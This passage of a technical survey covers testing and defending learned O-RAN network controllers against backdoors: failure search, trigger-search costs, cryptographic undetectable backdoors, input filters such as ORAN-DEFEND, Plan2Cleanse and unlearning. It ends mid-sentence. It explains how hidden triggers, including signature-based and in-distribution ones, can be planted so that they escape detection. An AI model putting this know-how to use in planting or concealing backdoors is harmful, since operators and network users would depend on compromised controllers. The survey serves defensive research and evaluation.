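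Ganiyu, Gajjar and Shah automated part of this work in *AI5GTest* (2025). One language model writes out the sequence of messages that the specifications require, and a tester approves it. Another checks that the messages captured on the network include every step in the right order. The system correctly classified all 15 recordings from a 5G testbed, seven as passes and eight as failures. Each test took less than an hour, compared with about 15 hours by hand in an industry pilot. Like other compatibility tests, it would not detect a harmful split of the PRBs.

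*The xApp Store* (2025) gets closer to testing decisions. It runs each xApp on a stand-in RIC with a simulated 5G network and compares the xApp's behaviour with its manifest, a file that describes what the xApp should do. An xApp with a backdoor would still pass unless the simulation contained the backdoor's trigger.

### Six steps in a test campaign

1. Define the unacceptable outcomes in terms of what users experience. For a low-latency slice, one such outcome could be that packets wait longer than 100 ms.
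2. Choose what the attacker can reach, such as one phone, the shared data layer or the training process, and how far the attacker may change each value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends stating this limit explicitly instead of just calling the test environment "noisy".
3. Record a clean baseline by running the controller several times without an attack. Repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance.
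4. Search for conditions that cause the unacceptable outcomes.
5. Repeat the worst cases in a second environment, such as real radios after a simulator. If a failure disappears, the simulator may have caused it, or the second environment may be hiding it.
6. Retest after every update to the model, the RIC or the base station software. Repeat the old failures and then search again, because a fix can create a new weakness.

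*Deep Reinforcement Learning* also suggests testing network controllers in at least five scenarios: normal operation, high load, a failure, stress on the safety limits, and conditions that differ from the training data.

*GENESIS* (Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the last two steps. Its language-model agents test new network software in simulation, then on an emulator such as Colosseum, and finally over the air. After fixing a bug, the agents recreate the conditions that caused it and rerun the whole test suite. The design also includes attacks on the network's signalling, which the agents may run only in an isolated part of Colosseum. However, the three case studies cover new network features, not attacks on learned controllers. *MANATEE* (2026) presents another platform for testing xApps and managing them throughout their life cycle.

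### Measuring harm to users

In *AI Testing Framework for Next-G O-RAN Networks* (2022), Tang, Shah and colleagues proposed judging a model by how often it decides correctly (correctness), how well it performs with invalid or noisy inputs (robustness) and how quickly it decides (efficiency). An operator also needs measures of the service, because these three describe only the model.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
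|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Successful attempts / all attempts | Whether the wrong decisions hurt anyone |
| Lost return | Return without the attack − return under attack | Any harm that the reward leaves out |
| Throughput | Data delivered per second | Delay, and badly served users if the figure is an average |
| Error rate | Damaged data blocks / blocks sent | Users who are sent nothing |
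| Service-level violations | Time outside the promised limits / total time | How far outside the limits the service was |
| Recovery time | Time from the end of the attack until service returns to its baseline | How bad the service was in the meantime |

A highly accurate model can still harm users. In the slicing example from the first section, the xApp wrongly cut the low-latency slice to 8 PRBs, and one second later the queue held 4.5 Mbit. Suppose the xApp then restores 20 PRBs, which drains the queue at 2 Mbit/s. New packets wait longer than 100 ms until the queue falls below 1 Mbit, which takes another 1.75 seconds. Over one minute, the xApp made 4 wrong decisions out of 240, so it was 98.3% accurate, but the slice exceeded its delay limit for 2.75 seconds, or 4.6% of the time.

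The timing of errors matters too. An xApp that decides every 250 ms makes 345,600 decisions a day. If 1% of them are wrong, the errors add up to 14.4 minutes. Users might not notice these errors spread over the day, but they would notice a 14-minute failure during the evening peak.

The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on what the labels represent. The congestion classifier from Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues, for example, matched labels based on PRB use 97.7% of the time. Those labels may not reflect the service users get, because a cell using 90% of its PRBs may serve everyone well, and a user at the edge of a half-empty cell may have a poor connection.

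### Searching for failures

Testing random conditions is the simplest way to look for failures, but it is inefficient. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki explain in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) that most random conditions are either so easy that every controller copes or so harsh that every controller fails.

Tang and colleagues were early to propose a search for O-RAN, in which the results of earlier tests guide the choice of the next one. Their framework has a master-actor design. A central server reads a test script and sends instructions to several actors, which can run on different machines. An actor can behave like an xApp that exchanges data with the RIC, or like a phone that transmits through a software radio. To test a scheduler, for example, several actors could request capacity at once with different priorities. The actors can choose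 tests in four ways:

- Sensitivity analysis changes one or a few conditions at a time and compares the response with the expected one.
- Fuzzing generates many altered inputs. A genetic algorithm can keep the most revealing ones and vary them further.
- Adversarial learning generates realistic signals that break the assumptions behind the model.
- Reinforcement learning trains the tester itself, with a reward that rises as service gets worse.

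The 2022 article describes this design but gives no test results. It also notes that the O-RAN Alliance's end-to-end test specifications at the time did not cover how to evaluate AI models.

A search that simply minimises the controller's reward has a flaw, because it tends to find outages that no controller could handle. Hè and colleagues therefore search for high regret, the reward that the controller could have earned but did not:

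regret(e) = J(best alternative, e) − J(controller, e)

Here J is the total expected reward under network conditions e. The best possible result is usually too hard to calculate, so for most tests the researchers run several conventional algorithms under the same conditions and use the best score instead. If a jammer blocks nearly every PRB, all the algorithms do badly, so the regret is small. A learned controller has high regret if it fails to keep every slice within its limits when a simple rule would have done so.

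The researchers tested learned controllers for video streaming, internet congestion control and load balancing, but none for O-RAN. They found conditions in which each lost 43–64% of the achievable performance. In one case, on a fast link with occasional packet loss, the congestion controller's throughput was 94% lower than a conventional algorithm's.

The regret search found performance gaps at least 1.6 times as large as those any competing method found. For two of the three controllers, random sampling was the best competitor, ahead of three published search methods, which shows that a badly guided search can do worse than random sampling. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) explains that a well-trained policy earns high rewards in almost all conditions, so the reward gives a search little guidance. Its method concentrates on conditions where the task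 makes failure likely, and reduced the testing effort by more than half compared with random tests.

Testers can also overcount the failures a search finds. *DreamTest* (2026) warns that failures recorded during training may no longer affect the final policy, and that a search that starts from known failures may find them again. It recommends rerunning every case on the final policy and counting only new failures.

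### How long a search for a trigger takes

Finding a backdoor is harder, because only a particular combination of values may trigger it. If an xApp reads 20 measurements, each with 32 possible levels, and a tester tries one combination every 250 ms, testing every combination would take about 10^22 years.

- All pairs: (20 × 19 / 2) × 32² = 194,560 tests, or 13.5 hours
- All triples: (20 × 19 × 18 / 6) × 32³ = 37.4 million tests, or 108 days

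The search of all pairs would cover the two-measurement, in-range trigger from *How to Poison an xApp*. It might still miss it on the first try, because the trigger activated the backdoor only about 90% of the time.

There are several ways to shorten the search:

- The tester can cover many combinations at once. Every test sets all 20 measurements, so it contains 190 pairs. With a suitable arrangement of the values, 1,024 tests cover every pair in about 4 minutes, and 32,768 tests cover every triple in 2.3 hours. The drawback is that these tests make many measurements unusual at once, which could hide the trigger's effect or cause strange behaviour for other reasons.
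- The tester can query the model directly instead of waiting for network reports. At 1 ms per decision, even testing the triples one at a time would take only about 10 hours.
- The tester can start with values missing from the training data, if the vendor provides access to that data.

Exhaustive search is impractical when a backdoor's trigger is spread over time. If the backdoor needs one pair of values in one report and another pair in the next, there are 194,560², or about 38 billion, possible sequences, and testing them all at half a second each would take about 600 years. Querying the model directly does not help enough, and longer sequences quickly become impossible to cover.

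A guided search can still find some of these triggers. Chen, Chin and colleagues tested this in *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) on a simulated mobile network whose controller assigns users to cells and sets transmission power. Their method simulates sequences of an attacker's actions and concentrates on those that reduce the controller's reward most. The table gives the share of searches that found a working trigger within 1,000 simulated episodes. PolicyCleanse, an older method, trains a second policy to look for triggers.

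| How often the backdoor responds to its trigger | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Moderately often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

None of the searches on clean models reported a trigger. If every search had the same independent chance of success, three Plan2Cleanse searches would find a rarely responding backdoor 98% of the time, while random search would need about 200 attempts to reach 95%. But some backdoors are harder to find than others, so repeating the search would help less than these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare triggers. It probably works best when part of a trigger already does some harm, because that harm can guide the search.

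### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a controller fails in each run with probability p. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. If the developer then changes the controller, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

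For small samples, the exact formula gives a slightly lower bound than 3/n. AI5GTest's 15 correct verdicts are consistent with an error rate of up to 18%. Only eight of the recordings contained a fault, so the system could miss up to 31% of faults. These bounds are too optimistic because the eight faulty recordings were not all independent: three came from the same procedure and lacked the same message.

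A controller's consecutive decisions are also not independent. Two decisions 250 ms apart depend on almost the same traffic, so a thousand consecutive decisions provide much less evidence than a thousand separate runs. Suppose a tester spends 50 hours on 300 ten-minute runs, each with different traffic, and sees no failures. The failure rate could still be as high as 1% per run, which would mean about 1,440 failures a day in a 1,000-cell network. Lowering that upper limit to one failure a day would take 432,000 runs without a failure, or more than eight years on a single testbed.

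The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, so it does not cover a trigger that ordinary traffic never contains. An attacker chooses the conditions rather than drawing them at random, so the bound also does not limit how often an attack would succeed.

For the same reason, a tester cannot apply the bound to the results of a search. A search looks for the worst conditions, so the share of its tests that fail is not the failure rate in normal use. A tester needs random runs to estimate how often failures occur and a search to find out how bad they can get.

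### Attackers who know the defence

A defence may work only because the test attack was not designed to get past it. *ORAN-DEFEND*, for example, filters an xApp's measurements, keeping the patterns that account for most of the variation in normal operation and removing the rest. Its main test used only backdoor triggers confined to the part of the measurements that the filter removes, and the defence recovered all of the return lost to four kinds of backdoor.

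They then removed this restriction, so the triggers directly lowered the reported data rates and raised the error rates. The defence now recovered at most 22% of the lost return for three of the four backdoors. These triggers were not designed to beat the filter, so an attacker who knew about it could probably do at least as well. Replacing the filter with an autoencoder raised recovery to 94–100%, but the researchers did not redesign the attacks to get past the autoencoder.

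Attackers with full knowledge of a defence may be unrealistic. A vendor that plants a backdoor may not know which defence each operator uses or how the operator has configured it. An operator that prepares only for attackers with full knowledge could reject a cheap defence that would stop most real attackers.

Some test attacks are also physically impossible. Hè and colleagues note that an attack calculated from a model's gradient can combine full use of a link with heavy packet loss on an uncongested link, which never happens on a real network. This objection is strong for a jammer, which can change measurements only through the radio signal, but weaker for a malicious xApp, which can write any numbers its permissions allow. Contradictory numbers are easier to detect, however.

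Secrecy is still a poor basis for trusting a defence. Researchers publish their methods, and a security company may sell the same product to many operators. The settings may not stay secret either. *ORAN-DEFEND* worked with as few as eight clean data samples, so an attacker with similar data could probably build a close copy of the filter.

A tester can address the disagreement by reporting separate results for attackers who do not know about the defence, those who know its method, and those who have a copy of it. It is reasonable to assume that attackers know at least the method. Testing against attackers who have a copy is more demanding, and matters most where a successful attack would do serious harm.

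Who runs the test also matters, because a company has little incentive to look hard for attacks that beat its own product. In *Can we recognize the attacks AI learns next?* (2026), the consultant Vish Nandlall argues that falling violation rates may not mean AI systems are safer, and calls for independent testing.

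## Detecting and filtering triggers around a model that cannot be changed

An operator may receive a vendor's xApp as a sealed program. The operator can feed it measurements and record its decisions, but cannot read the model's weights, see the training data or retrain the model. A search before deployment may also have missed a trigger. The operator can still clean the measurements before the xApp reads them, or replace a suspicious decision before it reaches the base station.

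### Why common scanners need more access

Neural Cleanse, a scanner for classifiers, searches for the smallest change that makes a model give any input a particular label, and repeats the search for every label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, that change is probably a backdoor's trigger. The search requires some clean inputs and the model's weights, which are needed to compute the gradient it follows.

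Another method, spectral signatures, searches the training data for poisoned examples. It compares the internal values that the neural network produces for examples with the same label, because poisoned examples often differ from the rest along one direction. An operator with a sealed xApp has neither the training data nor those internal values.

Full access would not necessarily help, because both methods come from work on classifiers. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) notes that Neural Cleanse failed on the poisoned policies that TrojDRL's developers tested. Chen and colleagues had a similar result in the Atari game Breakout, where a poisoned policy scored about 23 in normal play and 16 with the trigger. After treatment with Neural Cleanse, it scored 8 in normal play and 6 with the trigger, so the treatment lowered the score more than the trigger had.

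### What the theory of undetectable backdoors proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a vendor who trains a classifier for a customer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. The vendor keeps a secret key and can use it to slightly alter any input so that the classifier gives a different output. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

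The proof for customers who can only query the model uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The vendor adds a check to the model that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, so the model behaves normally on them. To activate the backdoor, the vendor writes a valid signature into the input.

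Such a signature could fit into an xApp's measurements. A common type is 512 bits long and would take up the last four bits of 128 numbers, and the xApp in the *ORAN-DEFEND* experiments reads 160. The changes would be tiny, but the attacker would have to control the numbers exactly, which requires access to the data on the RIC or on its way there. The guided searches of the previous section would fail against this backdoor, because a nearly correct signature has no effect and so gives no sign that the search is getting closer.

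This proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography depends on the same assumption. The signature check is not hidden from someone who can read the model. That person might recognise the check and reject the model, but could not produce a working trigger without the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from a customer who has all the weights and training data. The vendor runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. This stronger result covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, but not the deeper networks typical of reinforcement learning. It assumes that certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random data are hard to solve. Its trigger is also easier to copy because the vendor adds the same key to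 every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can calculate the key.

Both results concern classifiers, but the signature method would probably work for a slicing policy too, since a policy with 21 possible splits also maps each input to one of a fixed set of outputs. An operator therefore cannot treat a clean result from black-box tests as proof that a sealed xApp has no backdoor. The theory does not imply that real backdoors are this well hidden, and none of the four attacks described earlier (TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept) uses cryptography.

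Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison labelled data cannot obtain this kind of protection, because a training process that installs a backdoor has to learn which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same process and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor fails.

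In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. This helps little with a sealed xApp, because the operator has neither the weights nor labelled triggers. A malicious vendor can also write the weights directly, which the theorem does not cover.

Since detection can be impossible, Goldwasser and colleagues looked for ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. One way is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the outputs. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the trigger has almost no effect. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

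The in-range trigger in *How to Poison an xApp* sets power headroom to 15, when the normal values are 0 and 31. Noise large enough to hide that change would also blur the difference between 0 and 31, so the xApp would lose any information it draws from the measurement.

### Removing unusual directions from the input

Network measurements normally change in related ways, so they vary mainly along a few directions, each a particular combination of changes. A filter can keep the part of an input that lies along these directions and discard the rest, including any part of a trigger that lies outside them.

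Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this defence with a mathematical guarantee. The operator runs the policy in a clean environment, estimates the normal directions (the "safe subspace") and projects every later input onto them. The policy's expected return then stays within ε of the best possible return, even when the trigger is present, if the number of clean observations is on the order of

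D / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

where D is the number of values in each input and γ the discount factor. The guarantee also requires that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace and that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the policy's behaviour.

The filter worked well on two Atari games in the original tests. Chen and colleagues later tested it against a small patch on the screen, which lies outside the normal images. The filter raised the score in Pong from 0.03 to 0.97 out of 1.

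### How ORAN-DEFEND filters an xApp's measurements

*ORAN-DEFEND* applies this method to xApps and adds an alarm. Its test xApp reads eight KPMs: throughput, block error rate, and modulation and coding level in both directions, plus signal strength and the downlink signal-to-noise ratio. Each input contains the last 20 reports, or 8 × 20 = 160 numbers. The researchers rescale every number to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

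The operator first prepares the filter:

1. It runs the xApp in a trusted test cell and records n clean inputs.
2. It calculates their average, μ, and subtracts it from each input.
3. It finds the d directions along which the clean inputs vary most, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition. These directions form the columns of a matrix U. The main experiments used n = 2,048 and d = 20.
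4. It sets an alarm threshold τ that 99% of the clean inputs stay below.

During operation, the filter replaces each input s with

ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ)

and passes ŝ to the xApp. The size of the discarded part is

ρ = ‖s − ŝ‖

and the filter raises an alarm if ρ is greater than τ. With 160 numbers and 20 directions, this takes about 6,400 multiplications per decision, a negligible delay for the near-real-time RIC.

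For example, suppose the filter receives two measurements, downlink throughput and modulation level, which both average 0 after rescaling and are always equal in clean data. The only normal direction is then (1, 1), so the filter replaces both values with their average. The true input is (2, 2).

| Trigger added | Input with trigger | Input after filter | Size of discarded part |
|---|---|---|---|
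| None | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (3, −3) | (5, −1) | (2, 2) | 4.2 |
| (−3, −3) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| (0, −6) | (2, −4) | (−1, −1) | 4.2 |

The trigger (3, −3) raises one measurement and lowers the other, which never happens in clean data. The filter removes it completely and raises an alarm if τ is below 4.2. The trigger (−3, −3) lowers both measurements, as a weak signal would, so it passes unchanged and without an alarm. The trigger (0, −6), the sum of these two, would cause an alarm, but the xApp would still receive the harmful part, (−3, −3).

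The researchers measure how much of a trigger Δ lies outside the normal directions with

η = ‖part of Δ outside‖ / ‖Δ‖

η is the length of the part of the trigger that the filter removes, divided by the length of the whole trigger, although the paper calls it an energy fraction. The removed part is at right angles to the part that passes, so the part that passes has √(1 − η²) of the trigger's length. For (0, −6), η is 0.71, so the part that passes also has 71% of the length.

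If 1% of clean inputs exceed the alarm threshold, an xApp that decides every 250 ms would raise about 3,456 false alarms a day. Many would come in clusters, because each input shares 19 of its 20 reports with the one before. The operator would need a further rule, such as requiring a minimum number of alarms in a row before alerting staff.

### Recovery inside and outside the normal directions

The researchers tested the filter on 16,482 inputs from the Colosseum recordings. Their xApp had two actions, one normal and one harmful. They measured recovery as the share of the lost return that the defence restored:

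recovery = (return with defence − return under attack) / (normal return − return under attack)

In the main test, where every trigger lay outside the normal directions, recovery was 100% for all four backdoors. The discarded part also separated triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly. In a random pair of one triggered and one clean input, the triggered one would have the larger ρ 98% to 100% of the time.

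In the other test, which lifted this restriction, the triggers lowered throughput and modulation levels and raised error rates. The researchers also tested an autoencoder, trained only on normal inputs, that compressed each input to 24 numbers. They gave the xApp the autoencoder's reconstruction of each input instead of the original.

| Backdoor | Trigger length outside normal directions (η) | Trigger length that passes | Recovery with filter | Recovery with autoencoder |
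|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0% | 100% |

The paper reports two different recovery figures for the filter against SleeperNets, and the filter failed by either one. Two tables give 22.1%, and a third gives 7.5% for what appears to be the same test.

The alarm also failed on the three backdoors that the filter did not stop, where ρ identified triggered inputs little better than chance. With TrojDRL, triggered inputs had a smaller ρ on average than clean ones. Their low throughput, low modulation and high error rates were consistent with one another, so they looked like an ordinary bad connection with less random variation than usual.

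An autoencoder can do better because it can learn curved relationships between measurements, whereas the filter can represent only linear ones. However, the autoencoder's reconstructions lost about 12% of the variation in normal inputs, and the researchers do not report how the xApp performed with reconstructed inputs when no trigger was present.

The recordings used to prepare the filter must be free of triggers. When the researchers put triggers into 10% of them, the filter's recovery for BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero in the test with altered measurements, because the filter had learned to treat the trigger's direction as normal. An operator should therefore make the recordings in an isolated cell, where no outside phone or application can add false measurements.

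### How far the ORAN-DEFEND results can be trusted

The perfect recovery in the main test follows largely from how the researchers made the triggers. They took a harmful change to the measurements, removed the part that lay along the normal directions and used what remained. A filter that deletes everything outside those directions must delete such a trigger, but a malicious vendor has no reason to choose a trigger that the filter can remove. The test does show that the filter leaves enough information for this xApp to work normally, since the return came within 0.05 of its usual level.

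The task was also unusually easy to defend. The reward was the recorded change in service quality, minus a fixed penalty whenever the xApp chose the harmful action. A penalty of 0.12 at each of 50 steps, discounted at γ = 0.99, adds up to 4.7, almost the entire loss under attack. When the researchers set the penalty to zero, the return under attack was only −0.16. Recovery therefore measures how often the xApp avoided one action that was always wrong.

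A defence that replaced every input with the same average clean input would probably also have scored 100%, but it would make a real controller useless. This weakens the autoencoder's result in particular. A controller that divides 50 PRBs among three slices needs to know which slice is busy, and the experiment cannot show whether the reconstruction preserves that information.

The experiment also replayed recorded data, so the xApp's decisions could not affect its later inputs. On a running network, one harmful decision could lengthen a queue and produce inputs unlike any in the clean recordings. The filter would then distort true measurements just when the xApp needed them to recover. The researchers leave a test on a live RIC to future work.

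*ORAN-DEFEND* also reports that a small neural network distinguished clean inputs from triggered ones perfectly, even for the triggers that defeated the filter. The researchers trained it on labelled examples of both and tested it on separate episodes with the same kind of trigger. Triggered inputs therefore differ from clean ones in a way that a nonlinear model can learn. An operator could not build this detector, because training it requires examples of a trigger the operator has never seen. The autoencoder is more realistic because it needs only normal data.

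The TrojDRL backdoor worked in *ORAN-DEFEND*, although it had failed in MalO-RAN. The number of actions may explain much of the difference, because a policy choosing by chance would pick the harmful action half the time with two actions, but far less often with 21 splits. *ORAN-DEFEND* also put the trigger into half of the training episodes, a far larger share than any MalO-RAN budget. Both differences made its backdoors easier to plant, so its results are weak evidence of how the filter would handle MalO-RAN's SleeperNets backdoor.

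The theoretical guarantee offers little reassurance at these sample sizes. With 160 numbers, γ = 0.99 and an allowed error of 1 in the return, the formula from Bharti and colleagues gives 16 billion clean observations, millions of times the 2,048 inputs in the experiment. This is only a rough estimate because the formula leaves out constant factors.

The researchers also report full recovery with n = 8, which they describe as eight states in one place and eight episodes in another. Eight states can define at most seven directions once their average is removed, but the filter was supposed to use 20. Eight episodes of 50 steps each would be enough. Needing so little data is encouraging, but the result comes from the main test, in which the filter was almost certain to succeed.

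### Triggers that look like ordinary data

*ORAN-DEFEND* describes the filter's failure on some triggers as a previously uncharacterised limit of the method. The measure η is new, but Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) had already shown the failure in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*. They tested the filter from Bharti and colleagues in Breakout, where the player destroys a wall of tiles. The filter removed a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen. It did not remove a trigger consisting of one missing tile, because missing tiles are a normal part of the game. That tile could not go missing in normal play, so the trigger would not appear by accident.

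Such triggers are called in-distribution because they fall within the range of data the model normally receives. The power headroom of 15 in MalO-RAN is similar. If the normal values of 0 and 31 were equally common, their average would be 15.5. A linear filter would therefore treat 15 as almost perfectly normal, even though it never occurs in clean data, because the filter checks only whether an input lies along a normal direction. An autoencoder might learn that the values cluster at 0 and 31, but nobody seems to have tested either defence on this trigger.

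Ashcraft and colleagues studied how hard these backdoors are to plant. They trained models on four simulated tasks and counted a model as successful if it reached a 95% success rate. In the table, success for a poisoned model means success at the hidden behaviour.

| Task | Trigger | In-distribution? | Successful clean models | Successful poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a grid with a row of lava | Input values shifted or multiplied | No | 92.2% | 53.8% |
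| Cross a grid with scattered lava | Lava squares in a particular shape | Yes | 100% | 13.4% |
| Remember an object and find its match | Particular wall colours | Yes | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Drive a robot to a goal | Two moving blocks at set angles to the robot | Yes | 100% | 99.6% |

The difficulty depended heavily on the task. Even at the 13.4% rate, a vendor could train about seven or eight models on average to get one that worked, then deliver only that one.

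In the task with coloured walls, poisoned models often showed the hidden behaviour when the colours merely resembled the trigger, which could expose a backdoor. The researchers reduced these mistakes by also training the models to behave correctly when the colours were similar to the trigger, and a careful attacker could do the same.

An attacker can create an in-distribution trigger in the real world, without access to the model's inputs. For example, an attacker could connect phones to a cell until it had exactly 19 users, which would require neither a malicious xApp nor access to the E2 interface. The user count would be accurate, so comparing it with other sources would not reveal the attack. The drawback for the attacker is that such a trigger can also occur by chance.

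Vyas and colleagues proposed looking for these triggers inside the model instead of in its inputs. In a grid task, they recorded the activity of 64 neurons during 10,000 clean episodes and trained simple detectors to flag unusual activity. The best detected up to 92% of episodes containing a trigger, with 3% false positives. This approach does not change the model, but the operator would have to persuade the vendor to expose the neurons' activity while the xApp runs.

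### Replacing decisions with Plan2Cleanse

Plan2Cleanse, which the previous section described as a search method, can also protect a policy during operation. It can do this without the model's weights or any clean recordings. The attacker in its simulated mobile network controls one phone and activates the backdoor with a sequence of signals from that phone. The defence works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the operator searches for harmful sequences in a simulator and stores the ones it finds.
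2. During operation, a program compares the phone's behaviour with the stored sequences. If nothing is close, the policy's decision takes effect unchanged.
3. If there is a match, the program simulates the policy's proposed action and several variations of it a few steps ahead.
4. The network carries out the action with the highest predicted return.

A false match does limited harm if the simulator is accurate, because the original action remains one of the candidates. Unlike an input filter, the program does not alter normal decisions, because it acts only on matches.

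In the simulated network, this restored the average data rate to at least 95% of a clean policy's rate, even for backdoors that rarely responded to their trigger. Each replacement took an average of 26 ms on a desktop computer with a graphics card, which is fast enough for most control loops on the near-real-time RIC but too slow for one that must finish in 10 ms. The paper describes the settings inconsistently, as 50 one-step simulations in one place and 10 five-step simulations in another, but both total 50 simulated steps.

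Some of the benefit may come from the planning itself. In a simulated contest between humanoid robots, the protected policy won 53% of its matches, while a policy that never had a backdoor won 47%, so the planner evidently improved on the original policy's ordinary decisions. In a similar contest between four-legged robots, Plan2Cleanse won 31%, while PolicyCleanse, which retrains the model, won 40%.

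The defence needs a simulator that predicts the next few steps reasonably well and a copy of the xApp that the operator can query inside it. Chen and colleagues argue that moderate prediction errors are acceptable because the program only compares actions over a short period. They did not test it on a real network, where many phones act at once and the program would have to check each one. Two other 2026 proposals, *PolicyGuard* and *BehaviorGuard*, also aim to defend policies while they run.

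The defense also protects only against triggers that the earlier search found. The search did worse when phones were close to the base station, because a strong signal masked the trigger's effect. If the search misses a trigger, the program finds no match and carries out the harmful action.

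## Repairing a corrupted model without full retraining

Input filters don't change a corrupted model, but someone who has the model's weights can also try to repair it. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Privacy law prompted much of the research, because people can ask a company to delete their data, and a model may retain information from the deleted records. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning* that the same techniques can remove the effects of poisoned, mislabelled or outdated data.

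### Why an operator might avoid retraining

The simplest repair is to remove the bad data and retrain the model from scratch, but the training data may be unavailable. A vendor that sells a finished xApp usually doesn't give the buyer the training data, and *Markov Chain Monte Carlo-Based Machine Unlearning* (2022) points out that storage limits or retention rules can leave even the developer without most of it.

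Saving computing time is a weaker reason to avoid full retraining when the model is small. One neural network for a radio receiver, described below, took about a minute and a half to retrain. The savings matter more for an operator with a separate model in each of thousands of cells, or for a policy that learns in a slow simulator.

A retrained model also has to pass offline validation before it goes back on the network, and the operator may have to run an older model in the meantime. A model repaired by unlearning needs the same tests, because it too is a new model.

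The most serious problem with retraining is that it removes only the bad data someone has found. If some poisoned records remain, the new model can learn the same backdoor from them.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The definition of exact unlearning therefore compares probabilities. Let A be the training method, D the training data, F the part to forget and U the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

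Pr(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S) = Pr(A(D without F) ∈ S)

Exact unlearning produces models with the same distribution as models trained without the bad data. Approximate unlearning only has to come close to that distribution, and usually takes much less computation. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes certified methods, which come with a formal guarantee, from empirical ones, which rely on tests.

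Neither definition requires the repaired model to be safe. If F contains only half of the poisoned records, exact unlearning produces a model that is still corrupted by the other half.

### Training in separate shards

SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", makes exact unlearning cheaper by preparing for it in advance:

1. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each.
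2. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model after each slice.
3. In use, the models vote on each decision.
4. To remove a bad sample, the developer retrains only the model for that shard, starting from the last copy saved before the sample was added.

With 10 equal shards, removing one bad sample costs at most a tenth of a full retraining. If m bad samples are scattered at random, the chance that a particular shard contains none of them is 0.9ᵐ, so the average number of affected shards is

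10 × (1 − 0.9ᵐ)

| Bad samples | Shards affected on average | Share of full retraining cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 4.10 | 41% |
| 10 | 6.51 | 65% |
| 20 | 8.78 | 88% |
| 50 | 9.95 | 99.5% |

With 50 bad samples, sharding saves almost no retraining. If there were 100 shards, they would affect about 39.5 shards on average, but each model would learn from only 1% of the data and would probably perform worse. An xApp would also have to run all 100 models before its deadline.

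Grouping the data by source works better if the attacker controls only one source. If all 50 bad samples came from one base station, they could all be in one shard, and the nine clean models could outvote the corrupted one until the repair was finished. But each model would train on fewer kinds of cell, which makes it more vulnerable to distribution shift.

*Machine Unlearning for Equalizer Classifiers in 6G Wireless Communication Systems* (Ngo, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a variant of SISA on an equaliser, the part of a receiver that recovers the transmitted symbols from a distorted signal. In a simulation, the researchers replaced some training samples with samples from much worse radio conditions. Full retraining without those samples took 92.6 seconds. Fine-tuning the affected shards took 16.5 seconds but was less accurate. Distillation on the good data, with the old model as the teacher,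 took 24.4 seconds and was almost as accurate as full retraining.

Skipping unaffected shards probably explains only part of this saving. If the symbols were equally common, about 12% of the 200,000 training samples were bad, and that many samples scattered at random would affect every shard. Both methods also saved time by starting from the corrupted model, which makes them approximate. The researchers knew which samples were bad, and the distortion imitated natural radio conditions, not an attack.

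### Changing the finished model

Most approximate methods work on a model whose developer did not prepare for unlearning. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the bad samples, usually while continuing to train on good data.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* why this can move a backdoor instead of removing it. Suppose a classifier chooses how many PRBs a video slice gets, and the trigger is present.

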